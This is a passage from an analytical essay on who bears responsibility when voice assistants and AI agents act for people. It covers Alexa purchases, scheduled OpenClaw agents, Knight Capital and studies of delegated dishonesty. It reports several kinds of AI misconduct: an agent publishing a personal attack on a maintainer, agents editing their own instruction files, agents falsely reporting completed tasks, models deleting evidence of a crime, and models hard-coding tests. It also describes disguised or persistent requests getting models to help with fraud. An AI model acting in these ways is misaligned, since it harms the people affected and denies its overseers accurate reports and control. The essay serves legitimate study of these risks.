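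Makers can do much more than households to stop broadcasts from triggering devices. Schönherr and colleagues found that the early Echo stored 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, so it would ignore those recordings. Amazon keeps a larger set on its servers. If someone says the wake word on live television, Amazon, unlike a single household, can also detect that many devices have picked up the same sound at once and tell them to stop.

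Parents have more control over children's purchases if they know about the settings. In a guide to the Echo, Pullen (2017) explained that owners could turn off voice purchasing or require a four-digit spoken code. Both measures are still optional. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), voice purchasing is on by default, and the company asks for an adult's approval by default only when a child buys something through a skill made for children.

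An account holder can also restrict purchases to voices that the software recognises. But this setting doesn't cover Kindle books, Prime videos, Alexa skills or payments through Amazon Pay, as Amazon notes in *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. A similar voice or a recording can fool voice recognition, and a child can overhear a spoken code.

### Amazon's terms and the payment rules

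Amazon's terms place most of the responsibility on the account holder. By using Alexa, she accepts these terms on behalf of everyone who uses it under her account. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) also make her responsible for all activity under that account, and allow people under 18 to use Amazon's services only with the involvement of a parent or guardian. Amazon warns that Alexa may respond by "taking an action different from what you requested", and limits its liability to $50 unless the law requires otherwise.

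Those terms govern the account holder's relationship with Amazon. Her rights against her bank or card company come from payment law, and in the United States they depend on the type of card.

For credit cards, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014) define unauthorised use as use by someone who is not the cardholder, has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and brings the cardholder no benefit by using the card. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to think they had permission. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use.

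The Dallas parents could have argued that their daughter had no authority to buy a $160 dollhouse, which would have limited their loss to $50. The card company could have replied that the parents had connected the card to a device anyone in the house could use, had not set a code, and had benefited by keeping the dollhouse.

The definition fits a broadcast less well. The presenter had no authority to use any viewer's card, but it would be odd to say he had used one. If a device picks up the cardholder's own conversation and places an order, the rule may not help her, because it covers only use by somebody else. She may have to rely on the shop's returns policy, or argue under contract law that she never agreed to buy anything.

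Debit cards can leave the account holder worse off. Under an official comment on the American rule for electronic transfers, a consumer who lets a relative use her card or other means of access is fully liable for the relative's transfers, even those that go beyond her permission, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, applies this to a customer whose daughter used the customer's card for her own legal expenses and then for her boyfriend's release from jail. The bank did not have to refund the payment for the boyfriend's release.

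A parent who lets a child order songs by voice could face the same argument if the child orders a dollhouse. But the comment assumes that the consumer gave the child a means of access, and a smart speaker in the kitchen is less clearly a means of access than a card is.

A delay before an order becomes final avoids many of these disputes. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* for Britain give customers time to review an order for non-digital goods before it is final. The delay helps only if the account holder notices the order. Alexa's history, which includes recordings and transcripts of requests, can then help show what happened. But an account holder who has told Amazon not to save recordings may have only a transcript, which does not show who spoke.

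### Should the account holder bear the loss?

The account holder can easily prevent many losses, because she knows who lives in the house and can set a purchase code in a few minutes. Amazon cannot know whether a particular nine-year-old has permission to buy a game. The account holder also benefits from ordering by voice, and if she never had to pay for her household's mistakes, she would have less reason to prevent them.

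This argument is reasonable for children and visitors but weak for false activations. Amazon chose the threshold of 0.57, the available wake words and the default settings for purchases, and the account holder had no reason to know that the threshold existed. Google has let users adjust the sensitivity of its devices since April 2020, and a user who makes hers more sensitive takes on some responsibility for the extra activations.

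Makers of voice assistants have already faced claims over accidental activation, though about privacy rather than purchases. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million, subject to a judge's approval, to settle users' claims that it recorded private conversations after false activations, but it denied wrongdoing. Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

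A maker's default settings for purchases are a stronger reason to hold it responsible than its activation threshold. The Samsung results support the defence that every threshold causes errors and that a stricter one would block more genuine requests. But that doesn't justify letting a false activation make a purchase, because the maker could keep a sensitive threshold for timers and music and still require confirmation for every purchase.

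The device's maker should bear the loss when a broadcast or stray conversation triggers an order. A child's order is harder to judge. It is fair to charge an account holder who gave the child the code or ignored the child's earlier orders, but much less fair to charge one who had just plugged in the device and did not know that voice purchasing was on.

Two small studies suggest that people also divide the responsibility. In *Addressing Accountability in Highly Autonomous Virtual Assistants*, Galdon and Wang gave 50 people eight stories in which an assistant acted for a user and something went wrong. On average, 39% held the user accountable, while 54% chose the platform, the designer or the algorithm. In *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, Kianzad, Kim and colleagues showed 15 people videos of a voice-controlled washing machine that failed to clean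 clothes. The participants held the machine less accountable when the user had dictated the settings than when the machine had chosen or recommended them. The user spoke to the machine in every video, so the difference came from how much the machine contributed to choosing the settings.

The same distinction applies when the account holder gives the order herself. If she names a flight and a price and Alexa+ books exactly that, the choice was hers. If she asks for a cheap weekend away and it books an expensive, nonrefundable hotel, Amazon's software made the choice that caused the loss. Amazon's $50 limit applies in both cases, unless the law requires otherwise.

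## What changes when a loosely worded task runs on a schedule?

Someone who orders coffee by voice is usually still in the room when the device responds, and can tell it to stop. A scheduled task runs hours or months after the instruction, when the person who gave it may be asleep or may have forgotten that the task exists.

### A command that a clock runs

The traditional tool for scheduled tasks is cron, a program that comes with most Linux and Mac computers. The user writes one line per task, giving the time and then the command. The time has five fields: minute, hour, day of the month, month, and day of the week. For the weekly clean-up, the line might begin "0 23 * * 0". The asterisks mean "any" and the final 0 means Sunday, so the command runs at 11 pm every Sunday.

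Even an exact instruction can differ from what its author meant. OpenClaw, a free program that runs AI agents on a person's own computer, uses the same notation, and its user guide, *Scheduled tasks*, warns about the line "0 9 15 * 1". Someone might write this to mean 9 am on the 15th, but only if the 15th is a Monday. The scheduler runs the task on every 15th and every Monday, five or six times a month instead of once at most. The software has no discretion here. The person who wrote the line mistranslated what she meant, and the scheduler will repeat the error until she notices.

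### A sentence that an agent reads again at every run

With an AI agent, the instructor can store a sentence instead of a command. Suppose she tells OpenClaw to "keep storage tidy" every Sunday night. The scheduler, ordinary software outside the AI model, saves the task in a file so that it survives a restart. At the set time, the scheduler opens a new session and passes the sentence to the model. The model interprets the sentence, checks the disk, selects files and issues the commands to delete them.

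When the task is stored as a loosely worded sentence, the model decides again every Sunday how to carry it out, whereas a fixed command repeats a choice the instructor made once. The model may treat an unopened folder as clutter in April after leaving it alone in March, although neither the sentence nor the folder has changed. A different model may also run the task, because OpenClaw can switch to a substitute when the usual one is unavailable. Each run can start a new session, in which case anything she explained when she set up the job is lost unless it is in the sentence or the agent's saved files.

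*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) also describes a looser mechanism in OpenClaw called the heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, the software wakes the agent and prompts it to follow a checklist and report anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the agent replies with a fixed phrase that the software hides from the user. The agent can edit the checklist and the files that hold its operating instructions, so it can write the instruction it will receive at the next run without the instructor ever reading that instruction.

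Shapira and colleagues ran several such agents for two weeks while 20 researchers tried to make them fail. The agents very rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal by themselves. They kept asking people for detailed instructions, even one whose owner had told it to act autonomously. Bugs often kept scheduled jobs from starting, which may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no change after fixing their setup. At least with the models of early 2026, agents seem to work unattended for long periods only when a person explicitly asks them to.

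### How assistants fill in missing details

Scheduling is no longer only for programmers. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* credits OpenClaw with letting anyone who can type a WhatsApp message use agents that work from standing instructions. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on reducing agents' carbon emissions, cites OpenAI's Scheduled Tasks feature as an example of flexible scheduling, which is possible because users can wait for an agent's result without watching the steps.

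People who set up such tasks leave a lot out. Fixed defaults settle some of it, as in OpenClaw.

| Detail the instructor left out | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
| Time zone | Uses UTC for a one-off date and time, but the host computer's time zone for a cron line |
| Exact minute | Spreads recurring jobs due on the hour over up to five minutes |
| Where to send the result | Falls back on the session's history or the only channel available |
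| Which model to use | Uses the agent's default model |
| Which tools to allow | Adds no limit for that job |
| When to stop | Deletes a one-off job after it succeeds, but keeps a recurring job |

The model settles the rest, including what "tidy" means. Some agents also determine whether the user hears anything. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) describes one that turns a request into repeated checks on the outside world. After each check, it either alerts the user or stays silent. She can correct it after a needless alert, but she has no way of noticing when it should have alerted her and didn't.

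Software may have to interpret even a refusal. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which examines the code of several AI companions, describes one called Leon that offers help unprompted. If a model classifies the user's reaction as a refusal, Leon waits longer before its next offer. When a user answers "maybe later", the length of the wait depends on whether the model classifies that as a refusal.

An agent could instead ask once and keep the answer. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether agents ask their users for standing rules, which are long-term preferences that settle a recurring decision, such as "Never delete anything from the client folder." Asking uses up some of the user's patience, but the answer can prevent later errors. One question about a weekly task could replace a year of guesses, so it is more useful than the same question about a task that runs once.

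### What the delay adds

Circumstances can change before a scheduled task runs. Suppose the instructor schedules a command in January that deletes old files from a downloads folder, and a colleague starts keeping signed contracts there in June. The command will delete the contracts once they are old enough. An agent might notice the contracts and leave them alone, so discretion can protect against an outdated instruction. One system in *A Life of Its Own* instructs background runs to stop without notifying the user if they are obsolete. This spares her a pointless message, but if the model wrongly classifies a task as obsolete, she won't hear about the mistake. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) tests how agents handle similar changes by giving them tasks to carry out at a later time or event, with cues that sometimes cancel or reschedule those tasks.

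The agent can also change. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) showed that false information an agent reads on a social platform during a heartbeat can enter its memory and affect its later conversations with the user. This requires no hacking or hidden commands. The experiments used a version of OpenClaw from before a fix and did not involve real users, so they show that this can happen but not how often it causes harm today.

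An absent instructor has to rely on reports. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed otherwise. One said it had deleted an email that its owner could still see in the mailbox. Records can also disappear before the instructor looks. OpenClaw removes its session entries for isolated runs after 24 hours by default, so by Tuesday she may have only a run log from Sunday night.

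Permissions also have to stay open, because a job that runs at night needs access when she isn't there to grant it. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database was a leftover permission of this kind. OpenClaw lets users restrict the tools a job can use. For purchases, payment firms are developing signed mandates that limit what an agent may buy while the buyer is away.

A scheduled task can also repeat its errors, and the risk of an error grows with each run, as it does with each layer. If each run has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, a weekly task has a 41% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). A heartbeat every 30 minutes reaches 52 runs, and the same risk, in 26 hours.

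Treating each run as independent is more reasonable for an agent, which reinterprets its task each time, than for a fixed command, which repeats the same mistake until someone corrects it. One careful test can therefore reveal a good deal about a fixed command, as long as its surroundings stay the same, but a successful test of an agent is weaker evidence of what it will do on later runs.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

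Old instructions can do great harm without any AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share broker, lost more than $460 million after its computers ran code that it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's share markets, investigated and explained what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). The code was a stored instruction that ran long after people had stopped thinking about it, although it was not strictly a scheduled task, because a marker on incoming orders set it off.

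Knight's router took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. An old function called Power Peg had done this with a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

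In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, the marker activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

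Power Peg handled 212 customer orders and kept trading after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

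The software followed its code exactly, but people had given one marker two meanings, nine years apart, and no layer of the system could check whether 19,000 trades for one order made sense. The harm came from the delay, during which Knight forgot what was on its servers, and from the lack of any automatic limit. The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the failure and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the fault.

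The SEC brought its case against the firm for inadequate controls, and Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Courts dealing with contracts made by software may ask what the programmer knew when writing it, but the rule in this case concerned the safeguards a broker had in place. Holding the firm responsible is sensible, because the technician made an ordinary slip, while the firm had nine years to delete the code. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system without reviewing its wider controls against mistaken orders.

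### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, graph-drawing software downloaded about 130 million times a month. He described the events in a series of blog posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

The agent had proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. By the agent's measurements, the change cut the time for one operation from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. Willison (2026), a software blogger, notes that the project had labelled the task a "good first issue", meaning it suited newcomers. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib also requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code.

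The agent then searched through Shambaugh's past work and found that he had made similar improvements himself. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity, published it on its own website, and linked to it from the closed request. Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as facts and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. A second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable", and included a plan to monitor whether he responded. The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent continued submitting code to other projects.

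### What the instructor had set up

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. In a statement Shambaugh published, they said the agent's main job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. They also said they had told it to create cron reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and responding to comments, and to manage those reminders itself. So the agent controlled part of its own schedule and wrote some of its own later instructions.

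The instructor had the agent blog often about its work so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The instructor's main way of observing the agent was therefore to read what it had already made public.

The instructor's messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they typically replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Unlike many coding agents in the experiments on vague instructions, this one raised at least some matters with its instructor, who told it to handle them alone. The instructor says they did not order the attack or review the post before it appeared. When the agent later reported the negative reaction, the instructor told it only to "act more professional".

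OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their personality, and the software adds it to the model's input at every turn. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground when right and support free speech. The "only real rule" was not to leak private information or be an "asshole", and everything else was fair game. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary the file is, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training.

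The file also invited the agent to edit it, as long as it told the user. The instructor does not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech first appeared or changed, and an agent could have added them. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, another OpenClaw user describes finding that an agent had added a short section to its own file, though most of the standard text was unchanged.

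The loose wording and the schedule both contributed to the post. A fixed script that listed new comments every hour could not have written it. If the instructor had read each draft, they would have had a chance to stop the post, even with the same agent personality.

### Who could have prevented the harm

| Party | Before the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The instructor | Require approval for posts about people; answer the agent's questions; set rules for rejected code | Remove the post; stop the agent |
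| OpenClaw's developers | Require approval for public posts by default; prevent agents from editing their own instructions | Change the defaults for other users, though they could not shut down this agent |
| The model providers | Train models to refuse to write personal attacks | Block the account, if they could identify it |
| GitHub, which hosted the code requests and the website | Require automated accounts to identify a responsible person | Remove the post or suspend the account |

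The instructor could have done the most to prevent this with the least effort. A single rule, such as never publishing anything about a named person without permission, would have covered this case, although an agent might still have broken it. Removing the agent's ability to publish would have been more reliable.

OpenClaw's developers could have changed what happened when an instructor set no such limits. They already told agents, in the standard SOUL.md, to modify that file. But the program runs on users' machines, so, as Shambaugh points out, no central organisation could switch the agent off.

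The instructor used several models from different providers, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports, and Shambaugh notes that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. That excuses a provider for missing the overall pattern, but is a weaker excuse for the attack itself. Whichever model wrote the post could have refused without knowing what else the agent was doing, because the post itself accused a named person.

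GitHub could have acted on a complaint, but screening every page in advance would have been hard. In a later post, Shambaugh calls for rules that make agents traceable to their operators, hold those operators liable, and require platforms to enforce this.

### How much the agent did alone

Shambaugh gives his own odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
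| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval | 75% | Long posts in quick succession; an apology and no further attacks; the instructor's account |
| The instructor directed or approved it | 20% | An anonymous person whose story nobody can check, who could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward |
| A human was posing as an AI | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; many supposed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were apparently people |

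These are the personal estimates of Shambaugh, whom the agent attacked, but he gives evidence both for and against his preferred explanation. The best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. Shambaugh found that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This makes it very unlikely that a person was doing all the work by hand. It helps much less in choosing between the first two explanations, because the instructor could have sent a one-line order that left no trace on GitHub.

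The agent's own comments are little help. In one, it said it received guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident, which fits the instructor's account. But it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself. Shapira and colleagues' experiment offers some independent support for the first explanation. After one agent disabled its own email to protect a stranger's secret, its owner asked it to summarise the day and post about it. The agent published a long defence of its conduct that also revealed the secret's existence. A general instruction to blog can therefore produce a post the instructor would not have chosen, though the agent in the experiment did not attack anyone who had rejected its work.

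Much of the story remains unverified. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's operator and underlying model as unidentified. No outsider has confirmed that the SOUL.md file is genuine or established who wrote each line, and there are no public logs of the instructor's messages. It is also unclear whether one of the cron reminders started the run that produced the attack. The instructor's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", which are an admission as written, but they appear between two denials and are probably missing the word "not".

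The instructor deserves blame under either of the first two explanations. If they ordered the attack, they intended the harm. If they did not, they were careless in letting an agent with a combative personality publish without review and in telling it not to ask. They could reply that nobody would have expected a bug-fixing agent to attack a maintainer, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case. That is a reasonable defence for the day of the attack, but a poor one for what followed. The instructor left the post online even after the agent reported the bad reaction, and kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

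## Do people behave differently when a machine carries out their wishes?

The person who ran MJ Rathbun said they never ordered an attack. If that is true, the attack resulted from leaving the details to the agent. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people ask for worse conduct when they can leave the details to a machine. The results depend heavily on how people give the instruction.

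### Reporting ten die rolls

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), beginning with a common test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who lied and reported ten sixes earned 60.

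Study 1 randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and each of the other three had a different way of instructing a simple program to report for them. Study 2 repeated this with 801 people but let those in the three machine groups report for themselves if they preferred. About half did so, whichever type of instruction they were offered. The Study 2 results for those groups cover only the people who chose the machine.

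| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest in both studies |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
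| Goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Even when participants wrote explicit rules that left the program no discretion, the share who were honest was 20 percentage points lower than in the group without a machine, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Putting a machine between the person and the report therefore seems to matter by itself. But part of the drop may be because participants who wrote rules could do all their lying at once, while those who reported their own rolls had to lie repeatedly to earn the maximum.

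The drop between explicit rules and the goal dial was three times as large, about 60 points. With the dial, the program chose which rolls to misreport, so the participant no longer had to.

### Why a vague request may be easier to make

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. A rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" makes the lie plain to the person who writes it, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only set a goal. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking someone to minimise your taxes and looking the other way, instead of telling them which lie to put on the form.

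A vague instruction makes it hard for anyone else to prove what the person meant. Rahwan points out that a log may contain an instruction to maximise profit without showing whether it was an innocent goal or a veiled request to cheat.

The explanation can hold even if participants knew what the machine would do. When Köbis and colleagues showed the three sets of training data to a separate group, the group's most common predictions about the program's behaviour were correct.

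A follow-up experiment independently varied whether people could know what the machine would do and whether they had to call it cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, gave all 788 participants the same seven-point dial. Half could first see a table of the reports each setting would produce. Separately, half had a dial labelled from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating", while the rest had the original labels, accuracy and profit.

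The table made no significant difference. On a scale where 7 is the most dishonest, the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it. Participants did use the table, trying more than seven settings on average before choosing one, compared with fewer than three in the group without it. The new labels had a much larger effect, reducing the average from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of participants choosing the most dishonest setting fell from 31% with the original labels to 20% with the new ones, while the share choosing the honest setting rose from 11% to 30%.

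These results fit the idea that people avoid asking for something they would have to call cheating, and count against the idea that they cheat through a dial because they cannot tell what it will do. But the word "cheating" may also have changed what participants thought the rules were. As Engelmann and colleagues remark, it isn't obvious what is wrong with maximising profit in a paid online experiment, and some who chose profit may have believed the researchers were inviting them to.

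Another weakness of the comparison between the four groups, as Engelmann and colleagues note, is that writing six rules, picking one of three data sets and setting a dial differ in too many ways to isolate the psychological cause. One difference is the number of dishonest options. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the rate Köbis and colleagues found. A participant who moved the dial one notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat, although in Engelmann and colleagues' version that notch added only four points to the total.

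Far more than one in seven participants chose the maximum, so they were clearly not choosing at random. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead of counting honest people. The dial therefore increased cheating, but the fall from 95% to 15% exaggerates how many people became seriously dishonest.

### Requests in ordinary language

People usually instruct an AI agent in words, which can be as vague as a dial setting. In Study 3, 390 participants each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine, and they also reported the rolls themselves. Participants said they wanted some dishonesty in about 25% of the instructions they wrote, which is close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the 85% for the dial. Independent readers judged about 40% of the instructions to be dishonest, still less than half the dial's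 rate.

This result complicates the explanation based on vagueness. The writers could have typed "get me a good result" and left the rest to the agent, but most asked for honest reports. One possible reason is that the dial offered every participant profit as a ready-made option, whereas a person with an empty text box has to think of the dishonest request and put it into words.

Participants each wrote instructions for both a machine and a human, and they did not ask the machine for significantly more cheating. Some may have kept their two instructions similar to be consistent, which would hide a difference.

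A larger experiment, Study 4, did find a small difference. Its 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they intended a human agent to declare 85.0% of the income and a machine to declare 82.9%. This two-point gap means little for one person, but Köbis and colleagues point out that it would add up across a whole tax system.

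### Who carries out a dishonest request?

Human and machine agents differed much more in what they did with the instructions. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and gave the same instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The human agents could earn five cents for every report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

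Human and machine agents almost always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, humans complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. So even if people asked machines for no more dishonesty than they ask of each other, these machines would carry out more than twice as much of it.

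A human agent can decide whether to follow an instruction, and many of these agents refused to cheat. Their refusals reduced the instructor's control but protected whoever the cheating would have harmed. A person who gives a dishonest job to a compliant machine loses that check, along with the warning that a refusal might give her.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) refuse to cheat. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and the others with 98%. The researchers then added one of three messages: a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting. They put the message either in the deployer's background instructions or at the end of the user's request.

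GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused to cheat whichever message it received. The other three usually cheated unless the user's request ended with the outright ban. Ending the request with the ban also worked best in the tax task. But a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it, and a company that adds it automatically must know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid.

All these experiments involved small sums. In the die-roll task, the most dishonest participant gained 25 cents, with no risk of punishment. Köbis and colleagues reply that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, and that behaviour in the tax task predicts real tax compliance. This is good evidence that the tasks measure honesty, but weaker evidence of how much delegation affects honesty when a person could lose her job, especially as instructions to a machine often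 leave a written record.

### Do newer models refuse?

The four language models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of newer models use different tasks, and the models refuse far more often in some of them.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) reports a test in which 16 models monitored employees' messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then messages that they are trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that the employee has been dealt with permanently and orders it to delete the employee's messages. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

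Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests to cheat at dice, but a model that helps with a small lie may still refuse to conceal a violent crime, so the die-roll results can't be extended to serious wrongdoing. Newer models didn't always behave better. Gemini 3 Pro deleted the evidence in nine of its ten runs.

The wording of a request affects machines too. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked 16 models released between 2024 and 2026 to help with research misconduct such as inventing data. They wrote four versions of each request, from openly dishonest to heavily disguised. The models refused 79.4% of the most open requests but only 28.3% of the most disguised ones. Newer models generally refused more often, but disguise still worked on them.

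A vague request may be easier for a person to make and harder for a model to recognise as dishonest. Some dishonest requests will inevitably get through, because a model that refused every ambiguous request would also refuse many honest ones.

Users can get past a model's refusal by persisting as well as by disguising the request. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test in which 13 models received requests for help with dubious or fraudulent papers. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked only once. After simple follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model gave at least some help. Claude models were the most resistant. One of the two people who initiated the test works for Anthropic, though he took part in a personal capacity.

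A model may also cheat when nobody has asked it to. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 44 model versions coding tasks they could not complete honestly. The models cheated in 64.4% of 2,640 runs, nearly always by writing code that handled the test as a special case. GPT-5.2, which had tried to rescue the employee every time, cheated in all 60 of its coding runs and never disclosed the problem with the test. Several models from September and October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and the Claude 5.5 models, never cheated.

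Unrequested cheating could worsen the problem Köbis and colleagues identified, because a person who sets a goal may benefit from dishonesty she neither requested nor knows about. The latest results suggest that developers can largely prevent such cheating, at least in tasks of this kind. They don't show how the same models would respond to a user who asks them to misreport a die roll or her income.

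### People who delegate to other people

People used go-betweens to avoid responsibility long before AI agents existed. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants in three experiments either decided how much money to share with someone else or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing.

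Participants in these experiments could get a selfish result without asking for one, by repeatedly hiring the agents who gave away the least. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports, participants similarly preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

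The earlier work suggests that much of the effect comes from having a go-between, not from AI. A machine is more convenient because it is always available and may never refuse. It may also offer new ways to give instructions, such as the dial, which led to much more cheating than ordinary language did.

Delegation can also make people behave better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game in which group members must contribute enough money to a common fund or risk losing what they have kept. Groups cooperated more when players delegated their moves to artificial agents. A likely reason is that players who delegate commit to a plan in advance and can't abandon it when they are tempted to contribute less or are angry with someone who did. Delegation may therefore do some good when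 it makes people decide early, though it seems to do most harm when it lets them avoid facing a choice.

### The sense of agency

Moral distance might also have a more basic cause, which is that people feel less as if they are acting at all. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects the sense of agency. They can ask people to rate it, but people may give the answer that seems reasonable instead of reporting what they feel. Many researchers therefore measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency for an action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they are.

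Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported the effect in 2002. Participants watched a fast clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed a quarter of a second later. They then said where the hand had been at the key press or at the tone. Compared with trials that had only one of the two events, they placed the key press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval seemed 61 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch involuntarily, the two events seemed further apart. The researchers concluded that the mind links an effect to an intended action. Others began to treat a shorter perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

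Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied the measure to flying in 2012. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid conflicts in its path, using four autopilot settings that ranged from full manual control to full automation. As automation increased, binding weakened and participants rated their own control lower. Across that range, the autopilot takes over both choosing the manoeuvre and carrying it out, so the overall trend does not show which of the two matters more.

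In two experiments in 2015, Hannah Limerick and colleagues found weaker binding when people gave a voice command than when they pressed a key. The computer had no discretion in either case, so the difference seems to come from how the instruction was given. But speaking also differs from pressing a key in ways unrelated to machines. For example, a spoken word takes longer, so it is harder to say exactly when the action happened.

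In a study that Emilie Caspar and colleagues published in 2022, participants could have a mildly painful electric shock delivered to another person in return for a small payment. Some were commanders, who decided whether to order the shock, and others were intermediaries, who only passed on an order. A human or a robot then carried it out. The researchers found no difference in binding between commanders and intermediaries, whether a human or a robot delivered the shock.

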